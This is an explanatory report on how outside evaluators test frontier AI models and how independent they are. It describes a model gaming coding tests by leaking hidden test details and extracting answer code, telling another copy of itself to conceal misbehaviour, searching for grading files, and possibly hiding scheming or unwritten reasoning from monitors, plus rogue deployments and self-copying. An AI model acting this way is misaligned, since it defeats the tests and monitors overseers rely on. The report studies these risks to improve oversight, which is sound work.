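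METR wanted to estimate the model's "50% time horizon". As Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* explains, METR gives a model coding tasks that take people from minutes to a day, and calculates the length of task that the model completes half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon would complete about half of the tasks that take a person two hours.

GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on these tasks more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. Cheating here means exploiting a bug in the test, or using a forbidden strategy, instead of solving the task as set. In one case the model put code into its interim submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests METR would use to mark its work. In another it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR scored these attempts:

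| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Estimate beyond the reliable range |

Each rule has a flaw. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure can understate the ability of a model that might have solved the task honestly, while counting it as a success credits the model with work it did not do. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative, which is why the upper end of the interval is 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work. The test was already near its limit, since only five of its 228 tasks were designed to take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software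 tests more than any model before it*. METR did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement.

METR nevertheless concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not make fully automated AI research possible and did not meet the "Critical" threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. It based this on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The conclusion may well be right, and METR explained its reasoning openly. But the independent measurement had failed, and someone who hears only that an independent evaluator reached this conclusion will probably assume that such a measurement supports it.

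METR's access was more useful for judging OpenAI's monitoring. In some of the incidents, the model tried to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR was reassured that OpenAI had caught and disclosed such behaviour, since this suggested that the company would also catch something worse. But METR added that it might worry more if a later model misbehaved less, because that model could have learned to avoid detection. METR thought a conventional pre-release evaluation could not check for this. It also warned the public not to treat its work as formal oversight, in part because OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that depended on confidential information.

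### The tested version and the released version

METR tested the final checkpoint of GPT-5.6 Sol, but many evaluators work on earlier ones. In 2025, for instance, METR evaluated a GPT-4.5 checkpoint that was not the final one. A developer may keep training the model after the evaluators finish, which can fix a fault they found or add an ability they never saw. Charnock and colleagues note that a model may change a great deal even within a 20-day testing period. Starting earlier gives evaluators more time but makes it more likely that the version they test will be superseded.

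Changes continue after release. UK AISI recommends new tests when a developer connects a model to web search or other software, lets it process longer texts, or allows customers to train it further. Any of these can give a released model new abilities. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They propose that auditors state the conditions under which each finding holds, so that the finding lapses when those conditions no longer apply.

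Apollo Research raises a different objection, that even evaluators who receive exactly the version the public will use could miss scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend while hiding its intentions or abilities from them. In Apollo's analysis, a scheming model can escape detection only if it limits its misbehavior to situations its developers cannot effectively oversee, and if nobody understands its reasoning well enough to predict what it would do in other circumstances. Both conditions might hold for the final checkpoint but not for an earlier one. Signs of scheming could appear halfway through training, while the model's reasoning is still legible, and then disappear as training continues.

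Apollo therefore wants outsiders to examine intermediate checkpoints, the training data, and the developer's record of what it changed when something went wrong. It thinks scheming is likely to be much easier to detect during training, but is "very uncertain" about this. Apollo plans to do these assessments itself, so it has an interest in the answer. In July 2026 it wrote that no scheming model had yet emerged outside experiments, but its argument does not depend on having found one. A clean result from the final checkpoint is weaker evidence than it seems if a model that had learned to hide its scheming would have passed the same test.

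### Harm before release

The law requires crash tests for cars and choking tests for toys before sale, which is early enough because those products mainly endanger the people who buy them. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, published in January 2025, argued that powerful AI can cause harm before release. Thieves could steal an unreleased model, or employees could misuse it in secret. An AI agent working inside the company could pursue goals that nobody gave it, for example by sabotaging research or copying itself to outside computers. Testing after internal use has begun comes too late to prevent these harms. METR called pre-release testing "likely a necessary measure", but it also wanted developers to test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use, secure their models earlier, and disclose more about unreleased models.

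Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, added that developers will first use their most advanced future systems internally. According to OpenAI, the Hugging Face break-in involved two models, and the main one was a highly capable research model that the company used only internally. Evaluators who examine models shortly before release would not test a model that is not going to be released. The other was GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR had evaluated only weeks earlier, focusing on its capabilities. Apollo Research concluded that testing the final checkpoint could not have caught the incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Its chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, wrote that external deployment is "no longer the important barrier for harm".

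One proposed remedy is to require safety testing before a developer uses a model internally. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) suggests that the developer send an auditor a digital fingerprint of each new checkpoint, then use that checkpoint only for safety testing for a fixed period. The period would start at 10 days and might rise to 90. The auditor could also compare the fingerprint with that of the released model to check whether the two models are the same.

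The clearest case in which outside testing cannot shift accountability is when an unreleased model causes harm while the developer's own staff are using it. No evaluator or official has approved the model at that point. The developer alone decided to run it, on its own computers and under its own controls.

### Evaluation awareness

A clean result is also weaker evidence of safety when a model recognises that it is being tested. Apollo Research (2026) describes the worst case, in which a model capable of deception behaves well throughout a test and acts differently once in use. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn (2025) reported that signs of evaluation awareness had risen from 1–2% in Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 20.6% in experimental models, some of which searched the test environment for the file containing the marking program. Covert harmful behaviour increased when researchers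 suppressed this awareness and decreased when they strengthened it. If this holds generally, evaluators have been seeing models behave better than they would in use.

Models may not generally behave differently when they believe they are being tested. *scheming evals mislead in both directions*, a set of experiments published in July 2026, found that models acted about the same whether they believed they were in a test or in real use, and it cites similar results from researchers at Google DeepMind and LASR. But the automated tools for detecting scheming were so unreliable that it is unclear how far to trust this finding, and some of their errors came to light only when a person read the full records. An evaluator with a week's access has little time for such reading. Nobody can currently say how much a model's awareness of being tested weakens a clean result.

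### What 300 clean runs can prove

Suppose an evaluator runs a model 300 times on tasks where it might do something harmful, such as deleting a user's files without permission, and it never does. How often could the model still do something harmful in use?

Let *p* be the true chance of a failure in any one run. If the runs are independent, the chance of seeing *n* clean runs in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The higher *p* is, the less likely such a clean record becomes. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which its probability drops to 5%:

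(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

When *p* is small, this gives *p* ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n*, or almost 3/*n*. For 300 runs, the bound is about 1%. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but the evaluator has not ruled out 1%, which would mean about 1,000 failures in 100,000 uses. Lowering the bound to one failure in 100,000 uses would take about 300,000 runs without a failure, which is not feasible for tasks that take hours on a connection shared with other testers.

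All this assumes that the test is like real use. A model might instead recognise half of the runs as tests and always behave well in those, but never mistake real use for a test. Only about 150 runs would then provide information about its ordinary behaviour, and the bound would double to 2%, or 2,000 failures in 100,000 uses. If the model recognised 90% of the runs, the bound would rise to about 10%. If it recognised all of them, the 300 clean runs would be compatible with any failure rate.

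The assumption can also fail when the model does not recognize that it is being tested. An evaluator short of time might write ten tasks and run each one 30 times. If the model does the same thing every time it is given the same task, the evaluator has ten independent observations rather than 300, and the bound on the failure rate is about 26%. Real users will bring thousands of other tasks. Some will also look for ways to make the model fail, and will repeat and share whatever works, so no fixed failure rate describes what they can achieve. The calculation also applies only to the checkpoint that the evaluator ran.

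### What a favourable report supports

In the invented Larkfield case, the evaluator found that one version of the model, with particular tools and a particular amount of computing power, was about as good at breaking into networks as models already on sale. This finding makes a large and obvious jump in hacking ability less likely, and it lets Larkfield's executives check their own staff's results. It doesn't show that the safeguards will withstand determined criminals, that a later update is equally harmless, or that the model is safe in any other respect. Even a correct finding doesn't show that release is acceptable, because models already on sale may be dangerous too.

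When Larkfield's spokesman cited the test to reporters, he left out the dates, the version and the scope. Reporters could easily miss the omission, because most people know product testing from cars, toys and medicines, which have to meet a standard before anyone can sell them. Evaluators publish their reservations, but these reach fewer people than the headline finding. For example, METR's warning against treating its GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation as formal oversight is in a footnote. The public also can't know what an evaluator asked to see and did not get, unless the evaluator is free to say so.

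These limits weaken adverse findings less than reassuring ones. If an evaluator with three days and a slow connection gets a model to give working instructions for a weapon, more time or deeper access would not change the fact that the model can do it. Limited access therefore makes outside testing weak evidence in a developer's defense, but leaves much of its value as evidence against the developer. The developer can still contest an adverse finding. Evaluators with little time or context sometimes overestimate a danger, as Charnock and colleagues acknowledge, and the developer may have fixed the fault in a later version. But it then has to explain why the finding was wrong or what it changed before release.

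## Who pays outside evaluators, and who controls what they publish?

A finding against a developer does little to hold the developer accountable if the evaluator can't publish it. Agreements between developers and evaluators determine who pays the evaluators, what they can publish, and whether they can tell readers that something was left out. These terms became more generous to evaluators during 2026, but developers still control much of what the public learns.

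### METR's pilot with four developers

In May 2026 METR published its *Frontier Risk Report*, based on a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and their raw reasoning, along with non-public information about how it used and monitored AI. METR assessed whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without any human's knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly could have started a small one in February and March, but could not have made it very hard to stop.

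METR first wrote a private report for each company. The companies then approved the non-public information that METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report. The companies had no right to approve that report, but they received a draft a week before publication. In response to their comments, METR made minor edits for accuracy and added some information.

Earlier terms had been stricter. In contract excerpts that the company published in November 2025, evaluators agreed to get OpenAI's written approval before publishing. They also agreed to keep confidential the outputs of unreleased models, their own work based on those models, and the terms of the agreement itself. If OpenAI had rejected a report, the evaluator would have had trouble explaining why it hadn't published. OpenAI said its reviews protected confidential information and checked facts, and it listed reports by METR and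 Apollo Research among those it had allowed.

One of the excerpts makes an exception for disclosures required by a law or court order, but the evaluator must try to limit what it discloses and let OpenAI take part in the proceedings. Under such a contract, Larkfield's evaluator might have had to answer the hospital's lawyers, though not the reporters.

METR's pilot removed the developers' veto over the report but left them other kinds of control. A developer could leave silently at any point before it approved non-public information for publication. The four named companies stayed, but readers can't tell whether a fifth joined and left. Being able to leave also gave each company leverage while METR was still investigating, because a company that disliked its private report could have withdrawn along with its information.

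The companies could also redact or anonymise their own non-public information. METR told readers about a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. By that standard, almost nothing important was missing. But METR acknowledged that the companies had removed some interesting details that supported its main claims, and that it had not flagged each removal. Such details may add little to an estimate of risk across the industry, but they matter more to someone who wants to hold one company to account, because readers can't tell which company an anonymised incident involved.

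METR warned that it had not designed the pilot to provide robust accountability, and gave these concessions as the reasons. It still considered the pilot an excellent step forward, and called for clearer standards on what companies must disclose to the assessor and the public.

### The September pledges and the October negotiations

In September 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in had alarmed the public, Anthropic and OpenAI promised outside evaluators much more independence. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said evaluators should have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control", according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews, a fight over what gets* (2026). Days later, OpenAI said they should have "editorial independence". Sam Altman had also promised them "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems, according to NPR's *OpenAI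 announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

Access and editorial independence are separate promises, and a developer could keep one without the other. Only the company learns from an evaluator that sees everything but publishes nothing, while an evaluator that is free to publish but has little access can tell the public only about the little it saw.

OpenAI has set out four areas for outside assessors to examine and seven principles for their work, one of which gives OpenAI time to fix problems before evaluators disclose them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). Security researchers commonly accept such delays because describing an unfixed vulnerability helps attackers. But the public will then often learn of a problem and its fix on the same day, which makes the developer look better than an earlier announcement would.

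By October, Anthropic and OpenAI were negotiating over what editorial independence would mean in practice. Two people familiar with the discussions told Reuters that the companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators working inside them would carry trade secrets to competitors. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators, and barring anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time.

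These sources were anonymous, but the companies' replies partly support their account. Anthropic acknowledged approving reports from new evaluators, and OpenAI defended redactions as a way to protect confidential information, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026). Anthropic's approval of reports is hard to reconcile with Amodei's "without editorial control", unless the company uses that approval only to remove secrets.

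Even a developer acting in good faith would find that line hard to draw. Another person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that what a developer considers crucial intellectual property can overlap with what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk. For example, an evaluator might discover that a new training method, which may be the company's most valuable secret, teaches models to conceal their reasoning. If the company redacts the method, readers learn that the model conceals its reasoning but not why, and other researchers can't check the evaluator's explanation.

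In November, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR still reported the uncomfortable finding that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but the redactions left outsiders to take much of it on trust.

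### Who pays

METR does not take money from AI companies. Most of its income comes from donations, and it also has support from UK AISI and a contract with the European AI Office. It refuses donations made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies. But it does use "significant free tokens" from developers for its evaluations and research. Developers usually charge for model use by the token, a unit of text, so free tokens are a subsidy in kind. Evaluators need this subsidy more as tests grow longer and more expensive.

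Anthropic chose a different arrangement for its first large programme of embedded evaluators. In September it announced that it would pay Accenture, a consulting firm, to place evaluators inside Anthropic, but said that pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). The partnership is also meant to establish a full evaluation practice at Accenture, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026).

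Anthropic has both unpaid and paid evaluators. METR examined Mythos 5.1 and 5.2 without pay, whereas Anthropic will pay Accenture. A firm building a new business has an interest in keeping an early client, however honest its staff. Still, unpaid non-profits probably can't supply enough people to examine every large developer continuously, so someone will have to pay for most of the work.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

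Around the time of the October negotiations, OpenAI dismissed safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Wall Street Journal reported the dismissals first, and its sources said OpenAI had accused the three of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation (Sinkewicz, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*).

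*OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, describes the accounts both sides then gave in public. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and called this a breach of trust. It denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out. It did not say what the information was.

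Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for the two outside evaluators that investigated the Hugging Face break-in. He wrote that OpenAI told him he was losing his job because of how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was part of that job. Balesni had been working with other companies on ways to keep AI systems open to monitoring. According to a letter the three sent to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, he carefully removed sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

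These accounts do not settle who was right. A company can have good reason to dismiss someone who passes on its secrets, or it can treat inconvenient candour as a leak. To tell which happened, an outsider would need to see the messages and the policy, but OpenAI has published neither the evidence nor a detailed allegation.

The case can affect evaluators whatever the answer is. OpenAI staff now know that a colleague whose job was to deal with METR lost that job and blames those dealings. The three researchers wrote that the company's communications about the case had discouraged open disagreement over safety. If they are right, embedded evaluators will learn less, because they rely on employees to tell them where to look. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that employees help evaluators "find your blind spots".

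### OpenAI's four agreements

On November 16, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out common protocols for on-site work, disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. The evaluators can generally publish their findings after OpenAI has redacted confidential information. The four agreements otherwise differ a good deal.

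**Transluce**, a non-profit research lab, describes its terms in the most detail, in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Its staff will spend six weeks at OpenAI from early December, reviewing the tests the company uses to detect deception, manipulation and similar behaviour in its models. They can read the models' raw reasoning, many records of earlier training and test runs, and parts of OpenAI's written case that its models are safe, but Transluce says this access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers the computing costs, provides devices and workspace, and must approve each member of the team.

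Transluce controls the text of its report, with two restrictions. OpenAI can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information, and Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, though it will examine at least one. The second restriction keeps an important part of the subject out of the report, since the main model in the Hugging Face break-in was internal.

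Transluce will, however, give its complete, unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and it can take disagreements over access or redactions to that committee. If an internal model later causes harm that Transluce warned about, the committee's members will not be able to claim they weren't told. The arrangement therefore increases accountability inside the company, but outsiders can't ask about the warning because they don't know it exists.

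Six evaluators from Apollo Research will spend four months at OpenAI investigating whether models try to subvert their developers' control, and whether OpenAI would notice. Apollo will publish two reports. Under terms quoted by Mowshowitz, OpenAI can request the redaction of confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it can't request redactions just because a finding is unfavourable.

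Apollo can't publish anything based on conversations with employees unless it can establish the point independently or OpenAI formally attests to it. There is a reasonable case for this rule, since an engineer's casual remark may be wrong, whereas OpenAI will have to answer for an attestation that proves false. But the rule also lets OpenAI keep an employee's accurate warning out of the report by declining to confirm it, if Apollo can't establish it independently. NPR reported that evaluators must also involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who approaches them and is not on a pre-approved list. Few employees with doubts about their employer will want to raise them that way. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to people who are not on the list.

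In return, Apollo Research has the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, which it calls "meta-transparency" and considers essential to the pilot. It can report that OpenAI declined an attestation, say which questions it could not assess, and explain how a redaction affects its conclusions. Transluce has a similar right to report what access it requested, which requests OpenAI refused, and how the refusals affected its work.

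This right matters for accountability because it makes it much harder for OpenAI to cite a narrow or heavily redacted assessment as if it were complete. Under the 2025 contract terms, a developer could withhold evidence and the reader might never know. The developer can still withhold it, but the evaluator can now tell readers so, and the developer can expect questions about why. The right doesn't let readers see what OpenAI removed, and they may still be unable to judge whether the removal was justified.

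A dispute in early December showed how much the limits could matter. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote on social media that OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation (Faisal, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*, 2026). Researchers at Nightingale thought the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding (EconoTimes, *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*, 2026). It is too early to say whose description of the agreement is correct. But anyone who later reads about the assessment can find out that its scope was disputed, which would have been less likely if Apollo had signed away the right to discuss it.

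METR plans to carry out two assessments at OpenAI. The first will look for misaligned behaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run so far, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful attempts at tasks. METR can examine checkpoints, training and test records, and reports from OpenAI's monitoring, and it sets its own priorities within that run and the agreed access. OpenAI has preliminarily agreed to the second assessment, in which METR will again test the company's monitors.

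Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of AI models, will help monitor and debug training. Its findings will go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some of them. Mowshowitz thought this looked a lot like contract work. He also cited a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had refused. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence. Still, auditors rarely examine companies that recently wanted to buy them, and readers would want to know about the offer before relying on Goodfire's published conclusions.

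These arrangements fall short of the access Altman promised. According to Von Arx, only two of the evaluators seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Korbak called the September promise an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to abandon quietly. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling its separate commitments under the White House Accord. Mowshowitz found that plausible, but took the failure to mention Altman's promise as a sign of retreat. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the evaluators were getting deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. The company told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluation existed yet, and that it expected to deepen its relationships with the evaluators over time.

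### How dependence softens a finding

An evaluator that depends on a developer can be too lenient without lying. In its account of its pilot, METR says that its work relies on strong working relationships with companies, and acknowledges that this affected both the pilot's design and smaller decisions. METR offered the option of silent exit partly for this reason. It also set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions, avoided inviting comparisons between companies on safety or capability, and in some cases left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment.

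These decisions all favour the companies, though each is easy to defend. A careful evaluator should leave out claims it can't support, and four competitors might never have joined a project that ranked them. But if an evaluator resolves every close call in the developer's favour, its report can be too positive overall even when every sentence is accurate. METR stood by its conclusions, and nothing suggests they were false. Because it disclosed these pressures, readers can allow for them, which they can't do when an evaluator faces the same pressures and doesn't disclose them.

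METR's case also shows that refusing a developer's money is not enough to make an evaluator independent. An evaluator funded by donations still has nothing to evaluate if developers stop giving it access. Kalkar and colleagues distinguish engagements that a developer only agrees to from those it commissions and pays for. Payment can create a conflict of interest, but the developer controls the terms in both cases.

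The developer can also influence the results by choosing among evaluators. Suppose several organisations are equally honest, but one focuses on risks the developer handles well, or is slower to conclude that a problem is real. The developer can invite that organisation and be confident of a milder report without asking for any changes to it. The evaluators it passed over will probably have no findings to publish, since they never had access to the model.

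### The Gujarat experiment

The best experimental evidence on this problem comes from pollution control in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. The state required plants with a high potential to pollute to hire a private auditor, who measured their emissions and reported to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested whether a different arrangement would produce more honest reports.

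With the regulator's cooperation, they took 473 plants and randomly selected about half for a new system, which ran for two years. The other plants continued to choose and pay their own auditors. The new system differed in four ways:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, so the plant could not shop for a lenient one.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool instead of a payment from the plant.
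- Independent technicians returned to a random sample of plants and repeated the auditors' measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their reports matched the repeat measurements.

The old system was largely corrupt. Auditors reported many readings just below the legal limit. They reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (the fine soot and dust in chimney smoke), when 59% did. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the limit. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and were more truthful under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from replacing dishonest people with honest ones.

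The plants' emissions also fell by about 0.21 standard deviations on average, or roughly a fifth of the typical spread between plants. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which the regulator was also most likely to punish.

This is strong evidence that auditors respond to whoever chooses and pays them. It does not show how much each change contributed, because the researchers introduced most of them together. A funding pool like the one Anthropic said it would prefer would reproduce only one of the four changes. If developers paid into a pool but picked their own evaluators, the evaluators would still have a reason to please them.

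### From hundreds of plants to a few developers

Random assignment works best in a large market. An auditor in Gujarat who angered one plant had little to fear, since hundreds of others needed audits and the plant could not influence who audited them. Frontier AI has few developers and few organisations able to examine them. If a central body randomly reassigned four evaluators among four developers every year, one each, an evaluator would have a one in four chance of returning to the same developer the next year, and would return about every four years on average. The evaluator would not lose income by being harsh, but it would soon need cooperation from the people it had criticised.

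Some of the security measures that developers want would shrink the market further. If an evaluator embedded at OpenAI can't work at Anthropic at the same time, as the companies discussed in October, each evaluation organisation would need separate teams or have to turn work down. Frequent rotation also has a drawback that it did not have in Gujarat, where technicians could measure one chimney much like another. An embedded evaluator may spend weeks learning how a company trains and monitors its models, and a new assignment would waste much of that knowledge.

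The repeat measurements would also be harder to copy for AI. In Gujarat, a technician could return to the plant with the same kind of instrument and compare the reading with a legal limit. A second AI evaluator would need the same checkpoint, internal records and level of access, all of which the developer controls. There is no agreed standard for how often a model may deceive its users or how good a company's monitors must be, so two competent teams could disagree without either having been lenient. A second team could still catch some failures, such as a test that the first evaluator reported but ran badly, but it would have more trouble catching an evaluator that chose gentle wording or did not ask for an important document.

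The biggest difference is that the plants in Gujarat had to submit an audit, and the regulator could act on its findings. That is probably why more accurate reporting led to less air pollution. The AI developers in these pilots joined voluntarily, so they can decline to take part if they dislike an assigned evaluator, or narrow the scope if they dislike the direction of an investigation. Paying evaluators from a common fund would remove the conflict of interest in Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture, but it would not have changed METR's position in the pilot, because company money was not the problem there. Changing that would require someone other than the developer to choose the evaluator and guarantee its access.

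## Do developers use outside reviews as cover, or do the reviews expose them?

Developers can mostly choose whether to have an outside review, so they presumably expect to gain from it, perhaps by learning of faults early or by having an independent name beside a reassuring conclusion. A developer that mentions a test in a launch announcement could have either motive. Comparing the developer's description of a review with the evaluator's own is more informative, especially where the two disagree. METR and Anthropic have disagreed in public several times. Between October 2025 and November 2026, METR published five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, in which the company argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

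### How system cards present outside tests

A developer that wanted cover would tend to drop the evaluator's caveats from its system card and describe the scope of the tests vaguely. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 was instead clearer than the evaluator's own report about which model had been tested, according to Lucas Sato of METR, the evaluator. Several models shared the GPT-5 name, and METR's August 2025 report didn't make clear which one METR had tested. Sato explained in an online comment that it was gpt-5-thinking.

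OpenAI also published Apollo Research's unwelcome finding that GPT-5.5's written reasoning often showed signs of treating the task as a possible test. Anthropic said that METR's findings on Mythos 5.1 were consistent with Anthropic's own low-risk rating. That statement was accurate but incomplete, and it is easier to misread than OpenAI's disclosure.

This is only weak evidence that developers describe outside tests fairly. METR removed some material from its GPT-5 report before publishing it, so comparing the report with OpenAI's card doesn't show everything METR might have said. According to Sato, METR took out some long extracts from the model's reasoning, context about an interim report it had given OpenAI, and details of an "assurance checklist". He wrote that the removals didn't affect METR's conclusions.

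METR used the checklist to ask OpenAI about matters that could have made METR's measurements misleading, and METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says OpenAI's answers made METR more confident in the results. A developer that cites this kind of evaluation as independent support is therefore relying partly on its own assurances.

Outside tests can also replace work a developer might have done itself. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) lists "supplementation" among the purposes of third-party assessment, meaning that outsiders add to a developer's capacity to test its own models. This is sensible when outsiders have more expertise, for example in virology. But if nobody inside the company runs a comparable test, the outsider's result may be the only one, and the developer will depend on it when it has to explain the release.

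All these examples come from OpenAI and Anthropic, which both work with outside evaluators regularly, so they are weak evidence about developers that disclose less. They also come from product launches, whereas a developer has the most to gain from citing an outside test after a customer or bystander has been hurt. System cards can't show what the developer would say then.

### The 2025 sabotage review

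In the summer of 2025, Anthropic wrote a pilot report on whether Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 might sabotage people's work in ways that could later contribute to a catastrophe. It concluded that the risk was very low, based on three claims about Opus 4: the model was unreliable at complex tasks, it couldn't reliably hide its reasoning while doing them, and it was unlikely to have dangerous goals that stayed the same across interactions.

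METR saw Anthropic's unredacted report and an internal critique by another team at the company. It also interviewed employees and asked whether anyone had made a whistleblowing complaint about the report. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed that the risk was low but disputed several of the arguments. For instance, Anthropic had counted the model's weakness against jailbreaks as a sign that it could not carry out complicated plans. METR thought this was barely evidence, since a model can be easy to trick and still be very capable.

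A more serious disagreement was about hidden reasoning. Anthropic relied partly on the idea that a model would have to plan anything harmful in writing, where a monitor could catch it. METR thought Opus 4 could in theory do a good deal of simple, "instinctual" reasoning about misaligned goals without writing it down. If so, Anthropic was too confident in its monitoring. METR considered this a significant issue but didn't think it changed the overall conclusion, because the model's abilities were limited and experience with earlier models was reassuring.

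An earlier draft of the review listed 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones. The published version listed 3 and 9, largely because Anthropic had revised its report in response. Outside review improved the report, but the public therefore read a stronger argument than the one Anthropic first submitted. METR gave both sets of figures in a footnote, without which the review would have made Anthropic's original work look better than it was.

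Anthropic also asked METR to comment publicly on its redactions, and METR found them small, clearly marked and reasonable. A developer could use such a statement as cover, because readers have to take the evaluator's word for it. But on METR's recommendation, Anthropic also told readers more about the redacted evidence on how its models differed from one another. METR's staff acknowledged that their methods would not hold up against a developer that set out to game the review.

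### The reviews of spring 2026

METR dealt with revisions more openly the following year. It published separate reviews of the February 11 and March 3 versions of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. METR expected Anthropic to update the public report to match the March version, and promised another review if any changes affected its opinion. According to METR (2026), Anthropic had shown it five passages missing from the public text and answered more than two dozen questions.

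In May, METR reviewed another part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, where Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 and less capable models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR (2026) did not think the report adequately supported this conclusion.

Much of Anthropic's evidence was not public, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. This evidence included tests of how well the models did AI research, monitoring for signs of acceleration, and a survey on internal use of the models. METR thought the survey results revealed little about the overall level of risk. It objected to the sample size and to the questions' framing and level of detail, and noted that it had found in earlier research how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

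METR's deeper objection was that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before it could do all of it. A company might still need its researchers while its models improved much faster than before, leaving everyone less time to check each model.

METR criticised the argument but did not conclude that the risk was high. Even so, a developer can hardly cite such a review in its defence, and readers will naturally ask what other evidence the developer has. METR again published an original and an updated review, and METR (2026) advised readers to use the original, which covered the report as METR had first received it. That version let readers judge the case Anthropic had considered good enough before an outsider helped to improve it.

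Anthropic's next risk report came out in August 2026. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is METR's assessment of one part of it. Anthropic had the right to veto publication, but it redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions. The review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. The next review drew on far more evidence and caused Anthropic more trouble.

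### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Under a safety policy that took effect in July 2026, Anthropic has to recognise when AI is dramatically accelerating its own progress. Zinner (2026) explains the test in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*. The company meets the threshold if it observes or expects as much progress in one year as it would otherwise make in two, if automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the increase, and if it seems likely that continuing the trend would produce even greater acceleration. Doubling each researcher's productivity is not enough, because faster researchers may still have to wait for computers or the results of long experiments.

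In the public version of its August report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR had access to the private version, which was less definite. Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

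METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of Anthropic's indicators implied an acceleration factor of 1.97. At that rate, a company would need less than a week more than a year to make two years' progress. METR thought it would have been more informative to describe the acceleration as roughly twofold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that its models of July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not.

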